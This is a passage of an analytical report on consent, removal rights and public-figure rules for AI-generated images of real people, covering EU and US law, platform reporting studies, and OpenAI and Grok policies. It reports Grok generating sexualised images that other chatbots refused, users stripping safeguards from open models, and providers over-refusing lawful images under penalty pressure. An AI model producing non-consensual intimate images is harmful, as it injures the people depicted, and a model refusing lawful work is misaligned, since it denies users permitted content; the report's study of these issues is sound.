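These investigations rely on the regulator's judgment of how X managed risk across millions of images. A woman shown in one of those images can supply evidence, but the result doesn't depend on whether she consented. Seck and Maier argue that X should have thoroughly assessed its picture-editing feature before releasing it, and that the large number of sexual images makes it likely that X didn't do so in good faith. A proper assessment would have protected people in advance without anyone having to ask them.

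The Digital Services Act applies here because Grok is built into X, a very large platform. It doesn't apply in the same way to a separate undressing app whose users save their pictures privately, which is one reason legislators also wanted a ban in the AI Act.

### Denmark's wider model

All the specific offences and bans so far concern intimate images. In 2025, Denmark's government published a broader draft law, which would amend the country's copyright law to forbid making realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice available to the public without that person's consent. The ban would apply even to imitations that aren't sexual, damaging or deceptive about anything in particular.

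The draft would require ordinary people's consent before realistic fakes of them were made available to the public. If the man posted a picture of his colleague in a clown costume publicly, she could object without having to explain why. But she would have no control over a picture that he generated and kept, because the draft covers only making imitations available. The US Take It Down Act also deals with publication, though only of intimate images.

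The Danish draft exempted satire and parody, among other things, which would help the person who asks for the hospital-bed picture. The minister's refusal would count only if a court decided, after considering how the picture works as commentary, that it wasn't satire. So even under a law based on the depicted person's consent, a court would decide the hardest non-sexual cases.

In *Addition to the AI Act*, written for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) propose moving this kind of rule to the point when an image is generated. Providers of editing apps and general-purpose AI would need consent from any real person shown, except where artistic freedom or satire applies. They would have to recognise satire from the prompt alone. They would also need consent for harmless edits, such as removing a stranger from the background of a wedding photograph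 while leaving the guests in.

The table applies these laws to two versions of the colleague's picture and to the minister's.

| Law | Colleague in lingerie, kept private | Colleague nude, kept private | Minister in hospital bed, posted publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Usually not covered | Provider liable if the tool is meant for this or lacks adequate safeguards | Not covered |
| Creation offence in England and Wales | Man liable unless he reasonably believed she consented | Man liable unless he reasonably believed she consented | Not covered |
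| Data protection | Provider needs a legal basis | Provider needs a legal basis | Provider needs a legal basis, and free expression weighs in favour |
| Danish draft of 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Consent needed unless it is satire |

### Consenting to a picture that doesn't exist yet

Where the law does rely on the depicted person's consent, it assumes that she can give it meaningfully. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt this because of what they call a "consent gap" between what a person agrees to and what a system can later produce from that person's data.

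Part of the gap is what they call the scope problem. In their example, a voice actor records speech for a system that narrates audiobooks, but the trained model could make the same voice deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice. The actor can't evaluate such uses in advance because there is no limit to them.

This objection to the EU standard is weaker than it first appears. The ban requires consent to the particular generation, so the actor's audiobook contract would not count as consent to a sexual recording. Pistilli and Trevelin's argument explains why the rule has to be that narrow. If consent to training a model were enough, a person who accepted one set of terms would lose control over every later image.

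It is harder to explain how someone can give specific consent to a picture before seeing it, since a generator can produce very different images from the same prompt. The colleague might accept one and hate another. But people often consent to things whose details they can't foresee. Someone who poses nude for a photographer agrees before the photographs exist. Pistilli and Trevelin contrast AI with surgery, where a patient agrees to a known procedure, performed by identifiable people within a limited time, but even that patient doesn't know exactly how the scar will look.

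Consent to a generated image can have similar limits. Suppose the colleague lets her partner use one photograph until the end of the month to make lingerie pictures, without nudity, for just the two of them. She hasn't imagined each picture, but she knows what kind she is permitting and who will have them, so her consent seems specific enough to be meaningful. If she instead ticks a box in an app allowing "intimate content featuring your likeness", she can't know what pictures she has agreed to or who will make them.

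A provider could also show her each finished picture before her partner receives it, as Sora did with drafts. She could then catch results she didn't expect, although under the EU ban this couldn't make up for consent that was missing when the system generated the picture. When she requests the picture herself, the gap is small, because she chooses the words and sees the results. The system might still show more than she asked for, and the provider is responsible for preventing that.

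Pistilli and Trevelin's other main difficulty is that European data-protection law lets a person withdraw consent at any time, but removing one person's influence from a trained model is very hard and may require retraining it. This matters less for the colleague than for the voice actor, because the man supplies her face in an uploaded photograph. The provider can delete that photograph and refuse further requests, but it can't retrieve the pictures her partner has already saved. A permission that expires after a month is therefore safer for her than one that lasts until she remembers to cancel it.

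A verified account and a recorded "yes" can establish that the right person gave permission, but not that she gave it freely. Her partner could have been standing over her when she agreed. The EU standard requires consent to be freely given, which a provider has almost no way to check. This is another reason to keep permissions for sexual images narrow and easy to withdraw, and perhaps for a general-purpose provider not to offer them at all.

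### How good do the safeguards have to be?

The ban's effect on lawful images depends heavily on the words "reasonable and adequate". If providers can't tell which safeguards are good enough, they may protect themselves by refusing anything that looks risky, including classical nudes, medical drawings and pictures of invented adults. Seck and Maier complained in March that the drafts gave too little detail about which measures would be sufficient. They also urged legislators to be realistic about how much lawful content the restrictions might prevent.

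The final regulation addresses part of this complaint. Its preamble lists possible measures, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider therefore doesn't need perfect safeguards, and can compare its system with the best available. A regulator could use similar comparisons, such as the tests in which other chatbots refused the prompts that Grok accepted.

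Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann defend a flexible standard for a related reason. No provider can stop every attempt to get around its safeguards, so they would hold a company liable only if it failed to take adequate precautions. In their view, someone who strips the safeguards from an open model and builds an undressing app with it should be held responsible instead of the original developer. A fixed list of required filters would be clearer, but it would soon be out of date, and companies could comply with it while their systems still produced the images.

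The European Union defends the ban as narrow because it covers only realistic and intimate depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented, and leaves providers free to develop the underlying technical capabilities. This is a good answer to the charge that the ban suppresses political satire, since the hospital-bed picture falls well outside it. It is less convincing for artists and adult creators, because a filter can't detect whether someone has consented and may not be able to distinguish an invented face from a real one.

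The penalties will also push companies towards refusing too many images, even if the standard is well drafted. A provider that lets through too many prohibited images risks a fine of millions of euros, but the ban has no penalty for refusing lawful ones. The Commission could reduce that pressure by describing safeguards it would accept and giving examples of lawful images that providers needn't block. It has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

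## What happens when the depicted person objects afterwards?

When nobody asks a person's permission, her first chance to object usually comes after the image is online. A man might make a nude version of his colleague's beach photograph and post it from a new social media account. By then she can't stop him from making it, but she can report him to the police and ask the platform to remove it. Either option takes her a good deal of work, although he needed only a few minutes to make and post the image.

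### Finding the image and reporting it

The depicted person can object only if she knows about the image. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people come across such images of themselves in a casual search or hear about them from friends or strangers. Some people who have had this happen before pay a service to keep scanning for more.

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 adults in the United States who had tried to report intimate images of themselves. Several had trouble with the reporting forms because each form was designed for a single kind of violation. One participant's abuser had stolen erotic photographs, impersonated the participant on Instagram and run a website that solicited sex from the participant's followers. The participant had to choose between reporting impersonation,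 harassment or inappropriate content, and searched online for the option most likely to get a response.

Steps that people took to protect themselves could also make reporting harder. A teenager who kept blocking and unblocking the man threatening her on Reddit found that she could no longer report him there. On Discord, she had deleted the messages she needed as evidence.

Reporting often meant handling the images again. Someone stole one participant's nude photographs in a Snapchat breach and posted them with identifying details. The participant no longer had copies, so had to find the pictures online, take screenshots and send these to Google to report them, while worrying that someone might hack Google too. The websites kept putting the pictures back, and the participant filled in Google's form four to six times.

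Platforms often answered slowly or not at all. Tumblr left one woman's photograph up for two weeks, while people shared and downloaded it many times. Instagram told another woman that accounts using her nude photographs as profile pictures broke no rules. Her lawyer needed almost seven weeks and several lawsuits to learn who was sending her messages.

A third woman objected to a picture of herself in leggings. It was harmless among people used to such clothes, but an impostor was showing it to people from her Muslim community. She understood why that audience made the picture dangerous, but a form that covers only what a picture contains has no place for her to explain this.

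Two of the 13 participants were still reporting images at the time of their interviews. The others who gave a duration had spent anywhere from a few hours to two or three years doing so. A group this small can't show how common these experiences are, and people whose complaints went smoothly had less reason to volunteer. The study also leaves out people who gave up before starting a report. The interviews took place in 2025, before American platforms had a legal deadline for removal.

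The Applied Social Media Lab (2026) at Harvard criticises platforms that hide a reported image only from the person who reported it. On such a platform, the colleague would believe the picture was gone while everyone else in the office could still see it.

### Copyright complaints worked better

In the 2024 experiment, Li and colleagues used ten new X accounts to post 50 AI-generated nude pictures of five invented women, then reported each picture in the name of the woman it showed. They sent half the reports through X's form for non-consensual nudity and half through its copyright form, with messages as similar as the two forms allowed.

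X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours but none of the other 25 within three weeks. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group but took no action against the other five. The researchers attribute the difference to the law. The federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act requires platforms to act promptly on valid copyright notices, whereas in 2024 only X's own policy required it to remove the nude pictures.

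The experiment covered only X, and each picture had only about eight views, so X might have handled a widely seen picture of a real person differently. Still, the difference between 25 removals and none is too large to be due to chance.

But copyright is a poor substitute for a right to object. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Law of One's Own* that the statute's purpose is to protect copyright holders. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so the colleague might have a claim if her beach photograph was a selfie, but not if a friend took it. X also passes the complainant's name and street address to whoever posted the image, which is dangerous for a woman hiding from a former partner. In the researchers' preliminary tests, reporting one copy of a picture didn't remove a second copy, even when the same account had posted both.

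### What the Take It Down Act requires

The U.S. Congress has since given depicted people their own right to have images removed. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created criminal offences that took effect in May 2025, and it has required platforms to remove images since 19 May 2026.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) identifies seven offences, which cover publishing, or threatening to publish, intimate images of adults or minors, whether real or fake. Publishing an image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and threatening to publish a fake one carries up to 18 months.

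The Act calls a fake a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic intimate image of the individual. Whether the man committed a crime therefore depends partly on viewers' judgment. The colleague knows at once that the picture is fake, but the test is whether an ordinary viewer could tell. A crude cartoon is not a digital forgery under this test. A convincing fake with "AI-generated" printed across it is harder to classify, because someone who reads the label can tell that it isn't a photograph. If courts accept that argument, a label could protect the man from prosecution, even though the public in Kugler and Pace's experiments didn't think labels made sexual fakes less wrong.

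For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person didn't consent to its publication or voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that it isn't a matter of public concern. They must then prove that the man intended to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm, or did cause it. A conviction may therefore depend on the colleague's account of how the picture harmed her.

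The offences are also limited by the Act's definition of an intimate image, which comes from an earlier civil law and mainly covers nudity and sexual acts. The lingerie picture would usually fall outside that definition, as it falls outside the EU ban. The Act also doesn't define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court might decide that sending a picture to one friend isn't publishing it, although at least one federal court has interpreted publication more broadly in another context.

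The colleague has to prove much less to have the picture removed. She sends the platform a signed notice with her contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual. She doesn't have to show that it harmed her. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Only she or someone she authorises, such as a friend or lawyer, can file the notice.

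Her word therefore counts for far more at this stage than it did when the man asked for the image. The duty to remove images may not cover fakes, because the removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal section deals with forgeries separately. The Congressional Research Service thought a court could read the law either way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the duty, says it covers fakes, in advice that the Hays Post (2026) reprinted in September.

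### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began by sending letters shortly before the deadline to remind Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others of their obligations, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then warned 12 companies that offer undressing tools that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The FTC told them this wasn't a formal finding that they had broken the law, but that each violation could cost them up to $53,088.

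Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes three checks of the reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline. Such checks can establish whether a form exists, but not whether anyone acts on the reports. Repeating the X experiment would test the law better.

The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a report number and send updates on its progress. That would address the silence many of the interviewees described. If the platform hasn't removed the image within 48 hours of the request, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells the depicted person to report the platform to the agency. Her complaint can help the FTC build a case, but the agency chooses which platforms to pursue, and the image may still be up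 in the meantime.

### Could false notices remove lawful speech?

A system that trusts the complainant will sometimes trust someone who is lying or mistaken. A performer's former partner could sign a notice in her name against pictures she published herself. A politician's staff could report a satirical nude painting. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual images are a serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship".

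The incentives favour removal. The Act protects a platform from claims over an image that it removes in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Suppose a moderator thinks a notice has a one in ten chance of being valid. If the FTC were certain to act on every violation, ignoring the notice would carry an expected penalty of up to about $5,300, while removing the image would cost the platform almost nothing. Critics also object that the Act gives the person who posted the image no way to challenge the decision. The critics that the Congressional Research Service cites include the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which itself campaigns against non-consensual intimate images.

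The experiment on X gives these critics some support, although the researchers used it to argue for a legal duty. The 25 copyright notices carried the names of invented women and randomly generated addresses, yet X removed every picture.

Defenders of the Act reply that the duty covers only intimate images and that each notice must be signed and identify a particular image, so the minister couldn't properly use it against the hospital-bed picture. They also argue that speed matters more than certainty here, because a platform can restore a lawful picture but can't recall the copies people made of an abusive one. The woman whose photograph stayed on Tumblr for two weeks would probably agree. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing such images, but most of those laws lack a removal duty like the federal one, so the rulings don't settle whether that duty is constitutional.

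The defenders' argument justifies removing the image before reviewing the complaint, but it doesn't justify skipping the review. An appeal could protect the poster while keeping the image offline during the review. It would have to keep the complainant's details private, because some of the people Li and colleagues interviewed avoided further reports for fear that their abusers would file counter-complaints.

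### When the platform has to infer her objection

Viewers often see an image before the depicted person does, and a platform's rules may let those viewers report it. The platform then has to judge, without hearing from the depicted person, whether she consented. In July 2024 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ruled on this problem in *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures*.

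One image was an AI-generated nude that resembled an Indian public figure. A user reported it on Instagram, but nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it automatically. The same happened to the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case. The other image showed a man groping a nude woman who resembled an American public figure. Facebook removed it automatically because Meta had already added it to a bank of images that break its rules.

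The Board concluded that both images should come down, and asked why Meta hadn't also added the Indian woman's image to the bank. Meta answered that it had relied on press reports about the American woman's image and had found none about the Indian woman's. The Board warned Meta against relying too heavily on press coverage. Such coverage may help to show that a celebrity didn't consent, but newspapers rarely write about images of private people, who have to either put up with them or find and report every copy themselves.

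The Board recommended that Meta treat the use of AI to make or alter a sexual image as a sign that the person in it didn't consent. That would help the colleague, since no newspaper will report on her picture. It would sometimes be wrong about adults who generate sexual images of themselves, but they know the images exist and can tell Meta they consented.

### Finding copies automatically

Meta's bank relies on hash matching. When someone uploads an image, a program reduces it to a short code, called a hash, and compares that code with the hashes of known images. Unlike a notice system, hash matching can stop a copy before anybody sees it.

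Ofcom proposed in 2025 that certain services in Britain use this method to detect known intimate images. On 9 September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Under these measures, platforms take over some of the searching from the depicted person.

Hash matching can also make the first complaint easier. The StopNCII service lets a person create a hash of an image on her own device and share only the hash with participating platforms. The participant who worried about sending nude screenshots to Google wouldn't have had to send the pictures, at least to those platforms.

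But the system needs a copy of the picture, so it can't help the colleague until she or someone else has found one. Li and colleagues add that edited versions can easily escape detection. The man could also generate new pictures, each with a different hash. And a mistaken entry in a shared list could block a lawful image on several platforms at once.

### Forums that carry on regardless

A removal duty helps only where the site complies. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 4chan and two unnamed forums, all of which host sexual fakes. They looked at what happened after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepfakes, then one of the largest sites for such material, closed a week later.

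To estimate how busy each section for fakes would have been without these events, the researchers combined other pornographic sections of the same site to closely match its activity before April. They then compared the two afterwards. On one forum, the section for fakes had, on average, 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than estimated. A section for AI-generated images on the other forum had 103 more posts a week, though two related sections there showed no clear change. The 4chan board for adult requests had about 3,294 more posts a week.

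In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% asked for a sexual fake. The posts often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. If a mainstream generator refuses to undress the colleague, the man could post her photograph on the board, and other users would do it for him.

The data end in September 2025, eight months before the removal duty began, so these results don't show that the duty has failed. The study also can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure of MrDeepfakes, which may have sent its users elsewhere. On the first forum, activity started rising in March, around when British regulation took effect. The 4chan result is statistically weaker than the others, because the researchers had only nine sections to compare it with. The study does show that the prospect of a federal law didn't produce a sustained fall in activity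 on these sites, and the researchers found no evidence that any of them were taking images down.

### Where an objection takes effect

Removing a picture doesn't affect the tools that made it or the services that help people find it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology behind these images by the role they play. The table applies this map to the colleague's objection.

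| Role | Technologies | What her objection can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training data, models, apps | Prompt a provider to delete her photograph and refuse new requests | Erase pictures that the man has saved |
| Distribution | Social networks, forums and other channels | Trigger the 48-hour duty on a platform covered by US law | Make a site comply, or reach email |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising, app stores | Persuade a search engine to drop a link | Delete the image from the site behind the link |
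| Infrastructure | Developer platforms, hosting and similar services | Alert a company that serves an abusive site | Use the Act to make the company withdraw its service |
| Payment | Card companies, cryptocurrency | Alert a card company to a seller | Stop tools that are free |

Ding and colleagues read the federal Act as covering only distribution. The FTC's letters to undressing services do little to change this, because they concern the removal of images that appear on those services, not the creation of images.

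Action against the services used to make and share these images can affect many more images than a single notice. MrDeepfakes closed after a company withdrew an essential service, and an audit cited by Ding and colleagues found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 undressing sites. But users can move to other services. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face.

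A depicted person usually has no legal way to start such action herself. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only five explicitly regulate technology companies, and most of the others target the individuals who make, request or share the images. Minnesota added a law in May 2026 that prohibits website and app owners from letting users undress people in pictures. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used to make a sexual fake if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. The colleague could supply evidence, but the attorney general would decide whether to sue.

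## Do public figures have less say over how they are shown?

The Take It Down Act lets the colleague have a sexual image of herself removed with little evidence beyond her own statement. If the health minister had the same power over the hospital-bed picture, the minister could use it to remove critics' satire. Many people therefore think public figures should have less say over how they are shown. The usual argument combines two reasons that don't always apply to the same people.

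One reason public figures have less say is that some of them hold power. A health minister decides how the health service spends its money, and patients live with the results. Those patients need to be able to criticise the minister in ways the minister dislikes, and journalists need to be able to show the minister without asking first. The other reason is fame. Someone who seeks an audience has accepted that strangers will discuss, imitate and mock them. Both reasons apply to the minister, who asked for votes, but only the second applies to a film actor, who holds no public office.

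The minister could reply that this justifies criticism but not convincing fakes, since a columnist can write that the minister is asleep on the job and a cartoonist can draw it. But satirists choose a form as well as a message, and the hospital-bed picture may be funny precisely because it looks like a press photograph. That is a good answer to the minister, who has no special authority over how people make jokes, but it doesn't justify misleading a voter who believes the picture is real.

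### Why the argument stops at sexual images

Neither reason justifies a realistic nude of the minister. Power matters because citizens have to judge what the minister does in office, and an invented sex scene doesn't help them judge the minister's handling of waiting lists. The argument from fame treats seeking attention as a kind of permission, but permission for one use doesn't extend to every other, so a candidate who asks people to look at her record hasn't agreed to fake nudes.

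Sexual fakes may also damage the public debate that the argument is supposed to protect. In the European Parliament, the targets are overwhelmingly women. If being targeted deters women from standing for election, voters lose candidates without learning anything from the fakes.

The hardest case is a minister who campaigns for traditional marriage while having an affair. The minister's sex life is relevant to their public role, and satirists will want to mention it. They can do so in words, or in a cartoon that nobody would mistake for a real image of the minister's body. A realistic sexual image would expose the minister without adding to the criticism.

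American law also treats sexually explicit and political deepfakes differently. Munshi (2025) reports in *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* that 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes by September 2025, while restrictions on political ones were struggling in court. Munshi's explanation is that the US Constitution doesn't protect obscenity. That can only be part of the explanation, because a nude picture isn't necessarily obscene.

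Sexual deepfake laws also face challenges. In October 2026, a federal appeals court put Minnesota's ban on undressing tools on hold while xAI argues that it restricts free speech, Reuters reports in *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the outcome may settle what an AI company must have known or intended before it is liable. That question is about companies and doesn't depend on whether the person shown is famous.

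### OpenAI's opt-out list

A provider has to decide whether to allow non-sexual pictures of a public figure who has neither agreed nor objected to them. OpenAI's DALL·E models, which came before GPT-4o's image generator, tried to block every picture of a public figure. OpenAI dropped that block in March 2025, in a passage Willison quotes in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. The company cited educational, historical, satirical and political uses, and said public figures could opt out.

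Jang explained the list in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. OpenAI wanted a policy that applied equally to everyone, and its staff didn't want to decide who was "important enough" for special treatment. So the company would let anyone its models could depict decide for themselves.

This avoids an awkward judgment, but it abandons the public-figure argument whenever someone objects. A minister's objection counts as much as a private citizen's, although the reasons for overriding it are much stronger. Satirists can depict only politicians who don't mind or don't know about the opt-out list.

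People with press officers, agents and lawyers are the most likely to hear about OpenAI's opt-out. Willison wondered whether there would be a "stampede" of public figures to use it. A local councillor or a retired athlete may be just as easy for the model to draw but have nobody to tell them about it. It was also unclear who could opt out, since the system card offered the option to public figures, while Jang offered it to anyone the models could depict. Opting out with OpenAI has no effect on other companies' generators, so a person who wants to stay out of all of them has to keep track of the whole industry.

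### Bryan Cranston and the opt-in rule

Sora took the opposite approach and blocked videos of living people until they registered their likeness. The block evidently wasn't reliable enough. According to Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, the actor Bryan Cranston alerted his union, SAG-AFTRA, to possible abuses, and talent agencies also complained. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a policy letting all artists, performers and individuals decide whether and how Sora simulated them. The union and the agencies welcomed it.

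Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, had told NPR that rightsholders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material. People can't feasibly find every video that uses their face either, and they can't object to videos they never find, which is the best practical argument for opt-in. Cranston also had a union that could take his complaint to OpenAI. An unknown actor with the same complaint would have depended much more on the default.

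An opt-in rule for actors deprives the public of little. Fans miss some synthetic performances, but actors earn their living by performing, and a convincing imitation competes with them. The public loses much more when the rule covers politicians. A minister who has never heard of an app blocks every video made with it about the minister's record by not registering, and the satirist's only recourse is to use another tool. People who would have watched the satire also lose out, without knowing what they missed.

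An opt-in rule therefore suits performers better than it suits people in government. OpenAI didn't make that distinction. In a joint statement about videos of Martin Luther King Jr., it acknowledged free-speech interests in depicting historical figures but, as Fortune (2025) reports, wanted famous people and their relatives to have the final say over the use of their likenesses. Under that principle, satirists would need a serving minister's permission to use the minister's likeness.

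### What OpenAI's policies said in 2026

Sora's rule ended with the app. For still pictures, OpenAI's April 2026 system card states that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people violate the company's usage policies, and the later card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 repeats this. Neither card mentions the opt-out list, so a politician couldn't tell from them whether it still exists. They also don't explain when a satirical picture becomes a political deepfake, which someone who wants the hospital-bed picture would need to know.

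Test results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 show that the system handles political and sexual requests differently. OpenAI reports that 90.4% of the political prompts designed to produce forbidden images led to an acceptable picture, and the safeguards blocked 9.2%. For sexual prompts, 10.4% led to an acceptable picture and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. But an acceptable picture may not be the one a politician's critic asked for. A picture of an anonymous official asleep in a hospital bed would presumably count as acceptable, but it would lose the point of the joke.

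### The voter's separate complaint

A voter who mistakes the hospital-bed picture for a photograph has a separate complaint from the minister's, one that would remain even if the minister had approved the picture. The minister's power doesn't weaken that complaint. Deceiving voters about a minister matters more than deceiving them about an actor, because people vote according to what they believe about ministers.

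At least 29 American states restrict AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). The best-known test of such laws began with a video that Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the ultimate diversity hire. Kohls labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. California's governor denounced the video and in September signed a law against materially deceptive election content, meaning content that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. Kohls immediately challenged the law in court.

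In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that the state could have restricted much less speech, for example by banning only false information about when and where to vote, or by paying for public education about AI.

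Two of the judge's other objections concern whose judgment the law protected. California's law punished fakes likely to harm a candidate's chances but not those likely to improve them, which the judge treated as viewpoint discrimination. This is also a strange way to protect voters, because a flattering fake deceives them just as much. Although the law was about deception, it mostly protected politicians' reputations.

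The other objection was that anyone who received the content could sue, whether or not it had harmed them. Viewers can judge well whether a video looks real, but the rule let any of them try to block it. Someone who disliked a joke about their candidate could have sued its author. Judge Mendez suggested limiting suits to candidates who had actually been harmed, as in defamation law.

California argued that the law allowed satire that carried a disclaimer. But the required text was so large that it would have filled the screen on many videos, and the judge concluded that it would "kill the joke". Kohls had already labelled his own video, so the dispute was about a compulsory label of that size. A small mark added by a provider would be a much lighter burden. The judge also noted that ordinary people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' satire for the real thing, so a picture can be sincere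 satire and still deceive some viewers.

A federal judge also struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). The law prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire. These decisions limit what governments may prohibit, but OpenAI and other private providers can still refuse to make the same pictures, so they have to decide how much deception to tolerate for the sake of satire.

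### Three fakes of one candidate

An ad from the 2026 Senate race in Texas shows how hard that decision is. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the ad, by the Republican Ken Paxton, in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico responded, "They are lying about a candidate in this race." The crayon is plainly a joke, but a viewer could recognize that and still believe Talarico had said the words.

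Two other ads differed in how, and how much, they deceived viewers. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the Republicans' Senate campaign committee showed a fake Talarico reciting social media posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier, with an easily missed "AI-generated" label in the corner. Viewers who missed the label would think the video was real, but they would be roughly right about what he had posted. Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that a political action committee showed him in a dress, singing a parody of "Favorite Things". Few people would have mistaken that for real footage, so his complaint would mainly be about ridicule, which candidates have to put up with.

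The invented monologue gives voters the strongest grounds for complaint of the three. But a provider would struggle to distinguish it from the recited posts, because both prompts describe a realistic candidate speaking certain words. The provider would have to check whether the candidate had ever written those words.

These ads also came from well-funded organisations attacking a rival, whereas the argument for satire usually concerns a citizen mocking a minister. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that Rogelberg cites, found more than $137 million of spending on 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024. More than 70% of the videos did not disclose the use of AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the later total of $187 million. Organisations that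 can buy this much advertising have the resources to label it, so a provider could reasonably demand more disclosure from a campaign than from someone sharing a joke with friends.

Labels wouldn't solve the whole problem. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan project, warns that an ad may influence voters even if they recognise it as AI, and that others may stop believing anything they see. Texas has done little to help voters. PolitiFact explains that the state bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a bill requiring disclosure stalled in the state Senate in 2025.

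### People who never asked to be known

Talarico is an easy case for the public-figure argument because he sought both attention and power. The argument is harder to apply to a hospital porter who becomes nationally known within a day after being filmed shouting at the health minister during a ward visit, or to a woman who posts baking videos for 3,000 followers.

| Person | Holds public power | Sought attention | Can answer a fake in public |
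|---|---|---|---|
| Health minister | Yes | Yes | Easily |
| Famous actor | No | Yes | Easily |
| Baker with 3,000 followers | No | Yes, on a small scale | Mostly to her own followers |
| Porter in a viral clip | No | No | For a few days, if reporters call |

The last column matters because a person who can reply to a fake has less need to block it. In a 1974 defamation case, the US Supreme Court gave public figures less protection, partly because they can usually answer back and partly because they have invited attention. The court thought it must be extremely rare for someone to become a public figure wholly against their will, but a person filmed on a phone can now become one in an afternoon. Rini and Cohen argue that being forced to deny a fake is itself a burden. That burden is heavier for a porter than for a minister with a press office.

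The porter can't reasonably object to a cartoon of the shouting match, since it really happened and people want to argue about it. But a realistic picture of him drunk on duty has nothing to do with the event that made him known, so his claim to control such pictures should be as strong as it was before the clip appeared. Otherwise, anyone could weaken a private person's claim by making them famous. The flour company could then have defended its posters of Abigail Roberson by pointing out how many people recognised her.

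The baker chose an audience, so she has to accept parodies of her videos and rude comments about her sponge cake. She didn't agree to a realistic video in which she insults her customers or recommends a brand of flour. She is quite vulnerable to such videos because many labelled pictures of her are online and she has no agent to tell her about an opt-out list.

A provider can't easily tell public figures from private people when someone requests an image. The AI model in the study of Grok's sexualised images often got people's public roles wrong, and Jang had good reason not to want staff making such judgments. A more useful test is whether the picture comments on something the person did in public. This test allows mockery of the porter's outburst and the baker's videos without exposing the rest of their lives, and it gives the minister's critics the most freedom because so much of what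 a minister does is public. The provider will still make mistakes, since it may know only what the requester has written about the porter.

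## Who may object for the dead or for a group?

Unlike the hospital porter, who can complain about a realistic picture of him drunk on duty, a dead person needs someone else to object, usually a relative or whoever manages the estate. Members of a community may also object to a picture of someone else, living or dead, because of how it affects them. A provider has to decide whether these people can only give evidence or can also permit or block an image.

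### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

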